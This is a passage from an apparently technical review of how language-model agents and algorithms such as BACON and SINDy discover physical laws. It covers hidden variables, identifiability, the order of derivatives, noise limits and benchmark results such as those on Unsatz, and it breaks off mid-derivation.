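In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a code interpreter helped the weaker models but lowered the scores of some stronger ones. They had expected it to handle the arithmetic and leave only the problem of discovery. Over all tasks, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 8.9% to 13.3% and Qwen3-235B from 30.9% to 33.7%, while Gemini-2.5-flash fell from 50.6% to 40.9% and DeepSeek-R1 from 43.4% to 37.4%. GPT-5 fell from 75.9% to 73.3%, a difference small enough to be chance.

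Zheng and colleagues explain this by what the models used code for. GPT-4.1 used it most often for arithmetic, which it does badly without code. GPT-5-mini used it to fit functions in 69% of cases, and they think this leads strong models to settle too early on a formula that is merely good enough. For example, in one heat-transfer task, Gemini-2.5-flash without code found that doubling one input, c, multiplied the heat by about 5.7. It then took the logarithm and found that the heat rises as c^2.5. With code, it tested a series of formulas with whole-number powers, all of which failed, and then submitted the textbook law, which its own data had already ruled out.

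The wider evidence for this explanation is weaker. Zheng and colleagues counted words that suggest exploration, such as "alternatively", and words that suggest checking, such as "verify". The share of exploration words dropped sharply when Gemini-2.5-flash could run code even once, but Zheng and colleagues call this result only suggestive. The agent could take only one action per turn, so running code may also have used up turns it needed for experiments. In the failed heat-transfer run, it reported that it had no turns left. Mandve and Fernando's tests fit either explanation. Left to themselves, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini took only about half as many measurements when they had an interpreter, although both recovered more laws with it. Giving agents a separate allowance of turns for code would show whether the problem was having fewer turns for experiments.

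## Hidden variables and laws the data cannot settle

Suppose a solver is looking for Newton's law of gravitation, but nobody has measured the masses. It can place any two of several bodies at any distance r and measure the force F between them. For each pair it finds that Fr² is constant, but the constant differs from pair to pair. To explain the differences, it has to suppose that each body has its own unmeasured number, and that the constant for a pair is the product of the two numbers.

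With three bodies, this idea fits any positive data. There are three pairs and three unknown numbers, so the solver can always find a match. If k_AB is the constant for bodies A and B, and G is set to 1, then m_A² = k_AB k_AC / k_BC, and the other two masses follow in the same way. With four bodies there are six pairs but only four unknown numbers, so the data can now contradict the law, which requires

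k_AB k_CD = k_AC k_BD = k_AD k_BC

Even then, the data don't fix the masses completely. Doubling every mass and dividing G by four leaves every force unchanged.

Masses at least stay constant. If an unseen third body moves near the two visible ones, the solver has to infer that something is there, how many such bodies there are, and what equation governs each, with no direct measurements to fit those equations to.

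### Properties that stay constant

BACON could already infer constant properties. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982), in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, gave one version a simulated form of Ohm's experiment. The program knew the batteries and wires only by name and received these currents:

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 3.4763 | 4.8763 | 3.0590 |
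| Battery B | 3.9781 | 5.5803 | 3.5007 |
| Battery C | 5.5629 | 7.8034 | 4.8952 |

BACON can't do arithmetic with names, so it gives each wire a number, its conductance, copied from the currents in the first row. The current from battery A therefore equals the conductance by definition. But in the second row every current is 1.1444 times the wire's conductance, and in the third row 1.6003 times. Neither pattern had to hold, so both are discoveries. The program uses the factors 1, 1.1444 and 1.6003 as the batteries' voltages. The true voltages were 4.613, 5.279 and 7.382, so it has recovered their ratios but not their absolute values.

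Specific heat works the same way in Black's law when the two liquids differ. Langley and Zytkow explain that BACON defines the property from one slope and then finds that two other slopes depend on it linearly. With water set to 1, mercury has a specific heat of 0.0332 and ethyl alcohol 0.456.

Another rule is to look for common divisors. Dividing the weight of hydrogen in a compound by the compound's volume as a gas gives 0.0892 for water and 0.1338 for ammonia, which are two and three times the common divisor 0.0446. The same calculation gives a divisor of 0.715 for oxygen and 0.625 for nitrogen. Those are 16 and 14 times the divisor for hydrogen, which matches the relative atomic weights of oxygen and nitrogen.

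BACON attaches one fixed number to each named object, so it cannot propose an object that nobody has named or a quantity that changes during the experiment. When a property belongs to a pair of objects, as friction belongs to a pair of surfaces, one number per object is not enough, and BACON keeps a separate value for each combination. Langley and colleagues say that it can handle only modest noise and that people have to choose its variables carefully beforehand.

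### Reconstructing a changing state

When a hidden quantity changes over time, the classical remedy is to use the history of the quantities the solver can measure. One reading of the position of a weight on a spring doesn't determine what happens next, because the weight could be moving up or down. A second reading a moment later resolves this, because the difference between the two gives the velocity.

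In 1981, Floris Takens proved a general version of this. If a system has m variables and follows a fixed rule, then under certain conditions 2m + 1 successive readings of a single variable determine the system's whole state. A system with three variables needs at most seven readings. Together, the readings trace a smooth, reversible distortion of the full system's path.

The theorem guarantees that a transformation back to the original variables exists, but doesn't show how to find one. Bakarji, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders*, trained a neural network to learn a useful transformation. One half of the network turns the delayed readings into a few new coordinates, and the other half turns those coordinates back into readings. Sparse regression (SINDy) is used to search for short equations that describe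 how the coordinates change. All the parts are trained together, which favours coordinates in which the equations are simple.

One of their tests was the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model:

x′ = σ(y − x)

y′ = x(ρ − z) − y

z′ = xy − βz

Here a prime means the rate of change over time, and σ, ρ and β are constants. The equations have seven terms when multiplied out. The method found a system with only six terms when it was given measurements of x alone.

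This answer would fail a strict test of recovery, although nothing in the measurements favours the original equations. Any smooth, reversible change of the hidden variables y and z gives different equations with exactly the same x. When variables are hidden, there is no single correct formula to recover, so testers have to judge a solver by its predictions or accept any of a family of equivalent formulas. Bakarji and colleagues also recommend designing the network on problems with known answers, but a solver working on a new system has no known answer to use.

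### Laws that no available experiment can separate

A law is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single it out from its rivals. This depends on what the solver can measure and which rivals it considers, as well as on the law. A standard model of prey x and predators y makes a good example:

x′ = ax − bxy

y′ = −cy + dxy

Suppose the solver can count only the prey. If there were twice as many predators and each ate half as much, y would double and b would halve. The term bxy would stay the same, and the second equation would still hold because each of its terms contains y exactly once. The prey would behave identically, so counting them more often or more accurately could never distinguish the two cases, but a single count of the predators would.

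*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) discusses this model and presents a program that detects such problems. The program calculates how much each measurement would change if each constant changed slightly. If some combination of changes leaves every measurement the same, the data can't determine the constants. For example, the concentration of a swallowed drug in the blood depends on the fraction absorbed divided by the volume it spreads through, so raising both by 1% leaves the concentration unchanged. The program then checks whether any experiment of the same kind would help. Taking blood samples four times as often doesn't help, but injecting the drug into a vein does, because the whole dose then reaches the blood.

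When an agent stops improving, the program can therefore direct it to keep searching, run a better experiment of the same kind, or try a different kind of experiment. Shetty and Braga-Neto applied the program to 62 systems from ODEBench, a collection of differential equations, with every variable and its rate of change measured. In 60 of them, a single run was enough to determine the constants. Unidentifiable constants seem rare when no variables are hidden.

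The form of a law can also be unidentifiable, even with everything measured. When a ball falls from rest, its speed v and the distance d it has fallen always satisfy v² = 2gd, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The data from one fall therefore fit both of these laws, for any value of k:

acceleration = g

acceleration = g + k(v² − 2gd)

Throwing the ball downwards would show which is right. In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) prove the general rule that a solution determines its equation, within a class of candidates, exactly when the only formula in that class that equals zero along the whole solution is zero itself. Here v² − 2gd also equals zero throughout the fall, so a solver that allows polynomials can't determine the law from that fall alone.

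Their results show that uniqueness disappears quickly as the class of candidates grows. In the table, u is a quantity that changes over time, and each prime denotes one time derivative.

| Candidate equations | When one solution determines the equation |
|---|---|
| u′ as a polynomial or other analytic function of u | Whenever u is not constant |
| u″ as a linear function of u and u′ | Unless u is constant or exponential |
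| u‴ as a linear function of u, u′ and u″ | Unless u is constant, exponential, a sum of two exponentials, a steady or damped oscillation, or one related special case |
| Any of these derivatives as an arbitrary smooth function of the lower ones | Only if the solution comes arbitrarily close to every possible combination of their values |

Preferring the shorter formula gives the right answer for the ball, but it can mislead in other cases. Scholl and colleagues describe a single wave that keeps its shape as it moves, which is a solution of the Korteweg–de Vries equation for shallow water. The same wave satisfies u_t = −c u_x, where the subscripts mean rates of change over time and along the water. This equation is true of any shape moving at a constant speed c. It is much shorter than the Korteweg–de Vries equation, so a solver that prefers short formulas would choose the wrong one. Data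 on a taller wave would expose the mistake, because taller waves travel faster.

More data doesn't entirely remove the problem. Morina and Holler (2024), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove that complete, noiseless measurements can determine the unknown parts of a model, but only for states the system visits. For other states, the answer depends on the solver's built-in biases. Noise adds to the difficulty, and Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, give thresholds beyond which it prevents us from judging uniqueness reliably.

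### Switching identifiability on and off

Shetty and Braga-Neto also invented a law whose identifiability they could switch on or off, and tested language-model agents on it. Two bodies attract each other, and a second force between them is proportional to βs₁s₂, where β is a constant and s₁ and s₂ are hidden charges. With one pair of bodies, βs₁s₂ is just a number, and nothing in the data suggests that it comes from charges. If there are several pairs with different charges, the number varies from pair to pair, which a single constant can't explain.

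The agents had four discoveries to make in order: the main attraction, a short-range correction to it, the existence of a hidden property, and the law of the hidden force. In all eight runs with several pairs, they discovered that there was a hidden property, but they did so in only one of eight runs with a single pair.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the instructions for the version with several pairs told the agents that the bodies differed in an unobserved property, which is most of what the third step requires. Those agents also had extra tools for fitting the data. In a follow-up, agents that saw several pairs but lacked the tools reached the third step in only two of eight runs, mostly because they missed the short-range correction. The experiment confirms that agents can't find what the data don't contain, but it doesn't measure how much difficulty a hidden property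 adds.

Shetty and Braga-Neto also checked *DiscoverPhysics*. In two of its eleven public worlds, the top grade for explaining the law requires the agent to name a "fractional operator" instead of a power law. The two descriptions give the same force, so no experiment can distinguish them. For each of 13 models, Shetty and Braga-Neto averaged the results on each world over five runs. In those two worlds, the models predicted the motion accurately in 15 cases and failed the explanation grade in all 15. In the worlds they judged identifiable, the models predicted the motion accurately in nine cases and failed the explanation grade in five. A score of zero on an unidentifiable task gives no information about ability, so testers should remove such tasks or change the question before estimating difficulties.

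### The design of Unsatz

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether agents can work out what a model of a system should contain. A program generated 80 systems, called worlds, from private random seeds, four in each of 20 domains such as mechanics, ecology, waves and networks. Agents know what they can measure and control, but not the equations, the number of hidden variables, or which measured signals are useless.

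In one ecology world, the agent can measure two populations and set the rate at which food arrives. Each population grows on its own store of food, which the other population depletes. The populations compete only through these stores, which the agent can't see directly.

Each experiment uses part of the agent's budget. The agent can choose the starting populations, change the food supply, add a pulse to one population, hold one fixed, or spend more of the budget on a longer run. It can also buy an assay, which gives the exact value of one hidden variable at one moment. The budget is 2.5 to 4 times what the agent would need to run a set of experiments sufficient to fit the true equations. Ji and colleagues confirmed that the set was sufficient in each world by fitting those equations, starting from the true constants. The agent writes its equations in a small modelling language, and a separate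 program fits the constants.

The score depends only on the predictions of the agent's final model. The tests use starting conditions outside the normal range, interventions that may have been unavailable to the agent, and runs up to ten times as long as usual. In worlds without randomness, the agent succeeds if its average error is below a tenth of the system's own variation in every group of tests. For random processes, the tests compare probabilities instead. Of the 230 models that passed, only six had the same terms as the true equations, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. The success rate depends heavily on the error threshold. Of 720 attempts, 115 would have passed with a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.1, and 462 with a threshold of 0.5.

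### Results on Unsatz

The nine models solved between 21% and 60% of the worlds, with one attempt at each:

| Model | All worlds (80) | Change over time (36) | Also vary in space (12) | Static or causal (16) | Random (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra | 48 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 38 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 24 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
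| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The differences among the bottom seven could be due to chance. Nine classical and neural methods, including SINDy and PySR, together solved 14 of the 64 worlds without randomness, while GPT 6 Astra solved 39. The nine methods couldn't choose their own experiments, but they received up to three data sets per world, including the one GPT 6 Astra had collected.

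Agents rarely failed for lack of data. For each of the 490 failed attempts, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations, with unknown constants, to data from the experiments the agent had run. The fitted equations passed the tests in 55% of cases. In another 37%, they passed only if the fitting started from the true constants, which suggests an error surface with many local minima, like the one that makes constants inside a sine hard to fit. The data were inadequate in only 9%. Exchanging data between agents also suggested that the equations were usually at fault. GPT's equations passed in 193 of 210 cases when fitted to a failed agent's data, while the failed agents' equations passed in only 11 of 197 when fitted to GPT's data.

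The agents' main problem was finding the right equations, even when they knew which variables affected which. In a network with twelve measured nodes, both GPT and DeepSeek found all sixteen links. GPT used equations in which one node's influence on another leveled off as the difference between them grew, and its error was 0.094. DeepSeek used linear equations, and its error was 0.97.

Agents also relied too much on a good fit. In an ecology world, DeepSeek's final model had a 76% lower error on the data than its first, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. DeepSeek had replaced a term that kept one population stable with one that let the population grow without limit. All the model's hidden variables were used to reproduce a signal that was only a delayed copy of another, and none represented food.

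Finding a mechanism once helps an agent find it again. In a separate test, agents tried to solve a world that shared a mechanism with an earlier one. Agents that already had a correct model of the earlier world succeeded in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. When the second world lacked the mechanism, both groups almost always failed.

### How much difficulty comes from hiding

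Hidden variables appear to make a large difference on Unsatz. The table covers every system that changes over time, except the networks and the random worlds. The single-variable row comes from subtracting the published totals.

| Hidden variables | Successful attempts | Success rate | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 of 135 | 71% | +0.9 |
| One | 29 of 72 | 40% | −0.4 |
| Two or three | 14 of 117 | 12% | −2.0 |
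| At least one | 43 of 189 | 23% | −1.2 |

The table partly compares different kinds of system, so the rise of more than a logit in difficulty per hidden variable may not be due to the hidden variables alone. Of the 15 worlds without hidden variables, 13 vary in space or involve time delays, compared with 3 of the 21 worlds with hidden variables. Agents did well on the spatial worlds in general, solving them in 81% of attempts.

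Ji and colleagues tested the effect of hidden variables directly by having four agents (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini) repeat those 18 worlds with every hidden variable measured and nothing else changed. Successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 72, with ten gained and one lost, an improvement of about 0.9 logits. The same agents had succeeded in 45 of 60 attempts on worlds that never had hidden variables, which is another 2.3 logits higher, so most of the gap between the two sets of worlds has other causes.

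The networks support this. Every node is measured, but the nine agents succeeded in only 12 of 108 attempts, about the same rate as in worlds with two or three hidden variables. Getting the number of hidden variables right doesn't seem to help much either. On the 18 worlds, 8 of the 69 attempts with the right number succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 93.

The number of hidden variables predicts difficulty partly because each one adds an equation that the solver would have to find even if the variable were measured. A difficulty score should count these equations as part of the size and form of the law, and add a separate amount for hiding the variable.

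The 0.9 logits from Unsatz probably underestimate that amount for most real research, because agents could request exact readings, called assays, of the hidden variables. They did so in 122 of 162 attempts on these worlds. They could also find out how many hidden variables there were, because a request for one that didn't exist returned nothing. Astronomers looking for an unseen planet can't request such readings. Running the same 18 worlds without assays would show how much harder it is to discover a variable that no instrument can read.

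## The order of derivatives

In the discussion under the Numberwang post by eggsyntax and ncase, a commenter predicted which language models could discover something like Newton's laws of motion. The commenter expected most models of early 2025 to succeed if they were given forces and accelerations directly. If they were given only distances and times, the commenter thought perhaps only OpenAI's o3 could do it, though all the leading models would be able to within six months. Acceleration is a second derivative, the rate of change of a rate of change, so a solver given only positions has to work it out. One of the post's authors agreed that a quadratic relation is harder to find than a linear one, but doubted that second order would add any further difficulty. He thought of second order as a concept that people impose on the data.

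The order of a law does leave a trace in the data, though. If h is a short time step and a is the acceleration, successive positions x satisfy

x(t + h) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − h) + h²a

A second-order law therefore links three successive positions, while a first-order law, in which position determines velocity, links only two.

But a solver can predict positions well without using this link. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on planetary orbits. A network given a long record of past positions fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, while one given only the latest positions calculated forces. The transformer in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) predicted orbits very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to output forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that changed depending on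 which part of the data was used. Accurate orbit predictions are therefore poor evidence that a solver has found the second-order law.

### Differencing noisy data

The commenter's view has a clear mechanism behind it, which is that differencing magnifies measurement error. Suppose a body moves in a circle of radius 1 and takes 2π units of time per orbit, so that its acceleration is always 1. A solver reads one coordinate every 0.1 units of time, with a typical error of 0.001. It can estimate velocity and acceleration as follows:

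velocity ≈ (x(t + h) − x(t − h)) / 2h

acceleration ≈ (x(t + h) − 2x(t) + x(t − h)) / h²

If the reading errors are independent and have typical size σ, the error in the velocity is σ/(√2 h), or 0.007, and the error in the acceleration is √6 σ/h², or 0.245. The acceleration estimated from positions is therefore off by about 24%, whereas an instrument that measured it directly with the same precision would be off by 0.1%. In general, the error in a derivative of order k grows as 1/h^k as the step h shrinks.

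A longer step reduces this error but adds another. The formulas treat the curve as nearly straight or parabolic over the step, and the resulting truncation error grows as h². The best step balances the two errors. For this orbit, with the usual five-point formula for the fourth derivative, the figures are:

| Derivative | Error from noise at a step of 0.1 | Best step | Total error at the best step |
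|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| Second | 0.245 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | 84 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

With the best step sizes, the second derivative is only about 3.5 times less accurate than the first, rather than 35 times. But better instruments improve higher derivatives less, because the smallest achievable error in the kth derivative is proportional to σ^(2/(k+2)), where σ is the measurement noise. Making the readings 1,000 times more precise makes the first derivative 100 times more accurate, the second about 32 times and the fourth only 10 times.

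These are errors in single estimates, but a solver can combine many estimates. On this orbit each coordinate obeys a = −kx with k = 1. A least-squares fit to 63 readings from one full orbit usually gives k to within 1%, even at a step of 0.1, because the errors of neighbouring second differences largely cancel. But the true law has an R² of only about 0.89 on the estimated accelerations. A solver that requires an R² of 0.999 would reject it, and some wrong formulas may fit about as well. Differencing therefore makes the form of a second-order law harder to identify than its constants.

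### Sparse identification

SINDy, the sparse regression program for systems that change over time, starts with a table with one row per moment and one column per variable. For each row, it estimates every variable's rate of change, usually by differencing, and calculates every candidate term in its library. It then fits a weighted sum of all the terms to the rates of change, sets the small weights to zero, and refits the rest until no more terms drop out.

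To handle a second-order law, SINDy treats velocity as a separate variable, so x″ = f(x) becomes x′ = v and v′ = f(x). If nobody has measured v, the program has to difference the positions twice.

Many laws describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, and these are partial differential equations. Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, extended the method to them with a program called PDE-FIND. Its library also contains spatial derivatives, such as u_x and u_xx, and their products with powers of u. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts, became the standard hard case because it contains a fourth derivative:

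u_t = −u u_x − u_xx − u_xxxx

The u_xx term makes broad ripples grow, the u_xxxx term damps narrow ones, and u u_x moves energy between them, which produces chaos. A 2016 preprint by Rudy, Brunton and colleagues, with the same title, gives the average error in the coefficients for several equations:

| Equation | Highest spatial derivative | Error without noise | Error with 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
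| Burgers | Second | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| Nonlinear Schrödinger | Second | 0.05% | 3% |
| Quantum oscillator | Second | 0.25% | 10% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | Third | 1% | 7% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Fourth | 1.3% | 70% |

The fourth-order equation has by far the largest error, but order doesn't fully explain the differences, since one second-order equation has a larger error than the third-order one. PDE-FIND identified the right terms in every case, even for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation.

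The published version reports coefficients of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.49 for that equation with noise, when all three should be 1. Rudy and colleagues attribute this to errors in numerical differentiation. With 1,024 grid points across 100 units of length, simple differencing at 1% noise would give errors thousands of times larger than the fourth derivative. PDE-FIND therefore fits polynomials to neighbouring points and differentiates those, but some error remains.

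It also matters which side of the equation the noisy derivative is on. Errors in the quantity being fitted, on the left, tend to average out over many readings. Errors in the library terms, on the right, don't, and they typically pull the fitted coefficients towards zero. A simple force law has acceleration on the left and needs only positions in the library, whereas the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has a fourth derivative in the library. The second time derivative should therefore cause much less trouble than the fourth spatial derivative.

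*MDBench* (2025) tested programs on ODEBench, where the equations involve only first derivatives in time. Most found valid equations in clean data. Genetic programs generally predicted the rates of change best when noise was below about 3% of the signal. The performance of ODEFormer, a neural network that outputs equations, fell rapidly once noise reached about 10%.

### Avoiding differentiation

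A solver can test a differential equation without differentiating the data. Take the law x″ = −kx, and choose a smooth function w that falls to zero at both ends of a time window. Multiplying both sides by w and integrating over the window gives

∫ w x″ dt = −k ∫ w x dt

Integrating the left side by parts twice moves the derivatives from x to w:

∫ w″ x dt = −k ∫ w x dt

In this weak form of the equation, both sides are weighted sums of the position readings. The solver chose w, so it knows w″ exactly. Each new window gives another equation for the unknown coefficients.

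For the orbit in the earlier example, a window two time units long with w = (1 − t²)⁴ gives the average acceleration with an error of about 0.0024 from noise, a hundredth of the error from a single second difference. The error still grows with the order of the derivative, but in powers of the window's width instead of powers of the much shorter step between readings. If the window is too wide, though, the signal's ups and downs cancel. Gurevich, Reinbold and Grigoriev (2019), in *Robust and optimal sparse regression for nonlinear PDE models*, found that the best window was about eight times the distance over which the data stay correlated.

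Their program had to choose from ten candidate terms, four of which belong to the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. It picked the right four in all 100 trials, even when the noise was as large as the signal. With 1% noise, the error in the coefficients was about 0.02%. The coefficient of the fourth derivative was generally slightly less accurate than the others, so high order no longer added much error.

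The weak form can also remove some hidden variables. Reinbold, Gurevich and Grigoriev (2019), in *Using Noisy or Incomplete Data to Discover Models of Spatiotemporal Dynamics*, studied a simulated fluid in which the solver could measure the velocity but not the pressure or the driving force. They chose w so that both unknown terms integrated to zero, and still estimated the other coefficients to within about 1% at 10% noise. An earlier method, which removed the hidden terms by differentiating the equation again, tolerated only 0.01% noise. In that study, hiding a variable made the law harder to find mainly by raising the order of the derivatives.

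Other programs have been tested on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. *PDE-LEARN* (2022) fits a neural network to the data and differentiates the network, while *Weak-PDE-LEARN* (2023) combines a network with the weak form. *Learning Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2022) uses the weak form and searches more thoroughly for the best set of terms.

| Program | Treatment of derivatives | Noise at which it found the right terms |
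|---|---|---|
| PDE-FIND | Differentiates local polynomials | 1%, with coefficients about half their true size |
| PDE-LEARN | Differentiates a neural network | Up to 15%, but not 20% |
| Weak-PDE-LEARN | Weak form | 50%, but not 100% |
| Gurevich and colleagues | Weak form | 100%, in every trial |
| Mixed-integer search | Weak form | Often at 300% |

The studies used different amounts of data and different libraries, so their exact limits aren't comparable. *Identification of partial differential equation description of nonlinear system from noisy data* (Väärämäki, 2026) compared the approaches on the same data. The methods that differentiate the data stopped finding the right terms at a noise level of about 0.0001, in a signal that varies between roughly −3 and 3. The weak-form methods still worked at about 0.1, a thousand times higher. Smoothing the data beforehand helped the weak form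 only when noise was strong, and could make it less accurate otherwise.

A more general way to avoid differentiating the data is to simulate. The solver proposes an equation, constants and a starting state, calculates the whole trajectory, and compares it with the readings. It then adjusts the constants to reduce the mismatch. *Data-Driven Discovery of PDEs via the Adjoint Method* (2024) uses this approach and calculates efficiently which adjustments help. On a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the error in the coefficients it estimated was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than PDE-FIND's.

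Simulating each candidate law takes more computation, and the fitting error can have many local minima, as it does for a constant inside a sine. Chaos makes this worse because a tiny error in a constant eventually makes the simulated trajectory diverge completely from the data. Fitting many short stretches of data instead of one long one reduces the problem.

### Chaotic systems

Partial differential equations give only limited evidence about order, because researchers keep testing the same few. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), a review, notes that there is still no widely adopted benchmark for them. The usual fourth-order example, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, is also chaotic, which may be part of why it is hard to discover. At 100% noise, Weak-PDE-LEARN recovered the Burgers and Korteweg–de Vries equations but not this one,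 and the paper suggests both the fourth derivative and the intricate data as reasons.

Collections of ordinary differential equations let researchers study chaos separately. *Chaos as an interpretable benchmark for forecasting and data-driven modelling* (Gilpin, 2021) assembled 131 chaotic systems from fields such as astrophysics and biochemistry. It measured chaos by the largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which two nearly identical starting states drift apart. The best forecasting programs tended to make larger errors on systems with higher exponents.

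The pattern was weaker for equation discovery. Gilpin gave four solvers the exact rates of change, without noise, so they didn't have to compute derivatives. Only DSR, which uses a neural network to propose formulas, made clearly larger errors on more chaotic systems. This surprised Gilpin, who had expected the difficulty to depend only on the length of the formula. He suggests that chaotic systems have more partial formulas that each fit one region of the data, which complicates the search.

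*Benchmarking sparse system identification with low-dimensional chaos* (Kaptanoglu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 70 of these systems to test which properties make a law hard for SINDy. Each system has three or four variables and only polynomial terms, up to the fourth degree. SINDy's library included every term in the laws. For each system, SINDy had five runs of 1,000 readings of every variable, with 100 readings per typical period, and had to estimate the rates of change by differencing. Kaptanoglu and colleagues then checked how well each of four properties predicted the error in those rates, using several versions of SINDy and noise levels of 0, 0.1% and 1%.

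| Property | How they measured it | Relation to error |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Weak, but stronger with more noise in one version |
| Time-scale separation | Main time scale divided by the shortest significant one | Weak for most versions, substantial for the weak form |
| Nonlinearity | Number of terms, weighted by degree | Weak, but stronger with more noise in one version |
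| Formula length | Bits needed to write the equations | Weak, but stronger with more noise in one version |

Most of the R² values were below 0.25, and the relation with errors in the coefficients was even weaker. Kaptanoglu and colleagues conclude that the program's performance doesn't depend significantly on any of the four properties. That may be slightly too strong, because an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, which would be useful in a difficulty score. But they reported the best of three types of fit for each property, which makes the relations look stronger than they are.

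Formula length had no strong effect, which fits the earlier results for FFX. This provides little evidence about how length affects genetic programs or language-model agents, which have to construct their terms instead of picking them from a library.

Time-scale separation may matter because of sampling. If the fastest motion is 20 times quicker than the main one, 100 readings per main period give only five per fast cycle. Differencing sampled data also introduces truncation error even when the readings are perfect, which could explain why the weak form did better than ordinary SINDy on clean data.

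All 70 systems use only first derivatives, so the study doesn't test order directly. But rewriting a second-order law in first-order form doubles the number of variables. For example, a body moving in a plane is then described by four variables, two coordinates and two velocities. A library of polynomials up to the fourth degree has 35 terms for three variables and 70 for four. *LLM-ODE* (2026) tested 91 systems and found that SINDy's performance fell sharply with four variables, while the performance of genetic programming guided by a language model declined less.

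### How much order matters

The evidence mostly supports the Numberwang post on the order of the derivatives itself and the commenter on what happens in practice. Order matters a great deal when the solver has to differentiate noisy or widely spaced readings, and much less otherwise.

Some benchmarks remove the problem entirely. *SynPAT* (Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues, 2025), a program that generates artificial physical theories, provides acceleration as a measured column labelled with its order, so a second derivative is no harder to use than a mass. *DiscoverPhysics* removes part of the problem. Its simulator returns noisy velocities as well as positions (*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, 2026), and agents can use a tool to fit the constants of a proposed law, so low scores there can't be blamed mainly on having to difference positions twice. Tools of this kind can make even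 partial differential equations manageable. Three agents solved all 12 of the Unsatz worlds that vary in space, where a separate program simulated their equations.

Even without noise, a higher order adds some difficulty because the solver has more terms to choose from. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the mixed-integer study's library combined powers of u up to the third with derivatives up to the fourth, which gives 19 terms. Stopping at second derivatives would have left 11. The difference is small for sparse regression but could matter more for a solver that builds formulas from individual symbols. A language model may also never try a term for acceleration, though this seems unlikely for ordinary mechanics because Newton's laws are so familiar.

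Testers should therefore count how many times the solver has to differentiate what it can measure and estimate the resulting error relative to the variation in the derivative, instead of adding a fixed amount to the difficulty score for each order. For the orbit, at the best step sizes, the error is about 0.1% of the maximum acceleration if the solver measures acceleration, 0.8% if it measures velocity and 3% if it measures only position. The score should give this error much less weight when the solver has a tool that simulates equations or uses the weak form.

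A direct test of the dispute would give the same agents the same force law in three versions, one with readings of position, one of velocity and one of acceleration, each with and without noise. The readings should be close enough together in time that truncation error is negligible. If the agents did equally well on all three versions without noise, the fact that the law is second order would add no difficulty of its own. Any gap that appeared only with noise would show how much difficulty, in logits, comes from differentiating noisy readings.

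## Noise, amount of data and choice of experiments

Noise limits what any solver can discover, however long it searches. If measurement errors are large enough, a simple wrong formula summarises the data as well as the true law does. More data raises the noise level at which this happens and a longer law lowers it, and a single equation describes the trade-off. In practice, solvers often fail at noise levels thousands of times lower than this.

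### From learnable to unlearnable

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) studied when noisy data can still identify the law that generated them. They generated data sets of 25 to 400 points from two formulas, added random errors, and ran the Bayesian machine scientist on each data set. They compared the formulas it sampled by description length, the number of nats needed to encode a formula and then the data given that formula. This length is small when the formula is short and fits the data closely. They counted a law as learnable from a data set if no other sampled formula gave a shorter description.

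With 100 points from one of the formulas, the true law always ranked first when the noise was low. Once the typical error reached about 0.6, in the units of the output, a rival formula ranked above it on some of the 40 data sets, and above 2 this happened on nearly all of them. Above about 3, the program mostly returned trivial formulas, such as a constant. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues describe the transition as abrupt and compare it to a phase transition in physics, although with 100 points it spans a threefold range of noise. With more data, the transition is sharper and happens at higher noise.

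A test of predictions would miss most of this. Both well below and well above the transition, the winning formula predicted new data about as accurately as the noise allowed. Its predictions were clearly worse than that only near the transition. On very noisy data, the noise swamps the error of a wrong formula, so a solver can earn an almost perfect prediction score without having found the law.

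### The upper limit on noise

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues derive a limit by comparing the true law with the simplest possible rival, a constant. Suppose there are N data points with a typical error of s, and the true output varies with a variance of V. The true law leaves a mean squared error of s². The constant leaves s² + V, because it explains none of the variation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true law therefore shortens the description of the data by

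(N/2) ln(1 + V/s²)

Against this, the law itself takes D more nats to state than the constant does. Each fitted constant also adds ½ ln N nats, since more data determine its value more precisely and a more precise value takes longer to write. If the law has k constants and the rival has one, the total extra cost is

D + ((k − 1)/2) ln N

The law stops being learnable when the cost equals the saving. Solving for s gives the highest tolerable noise:

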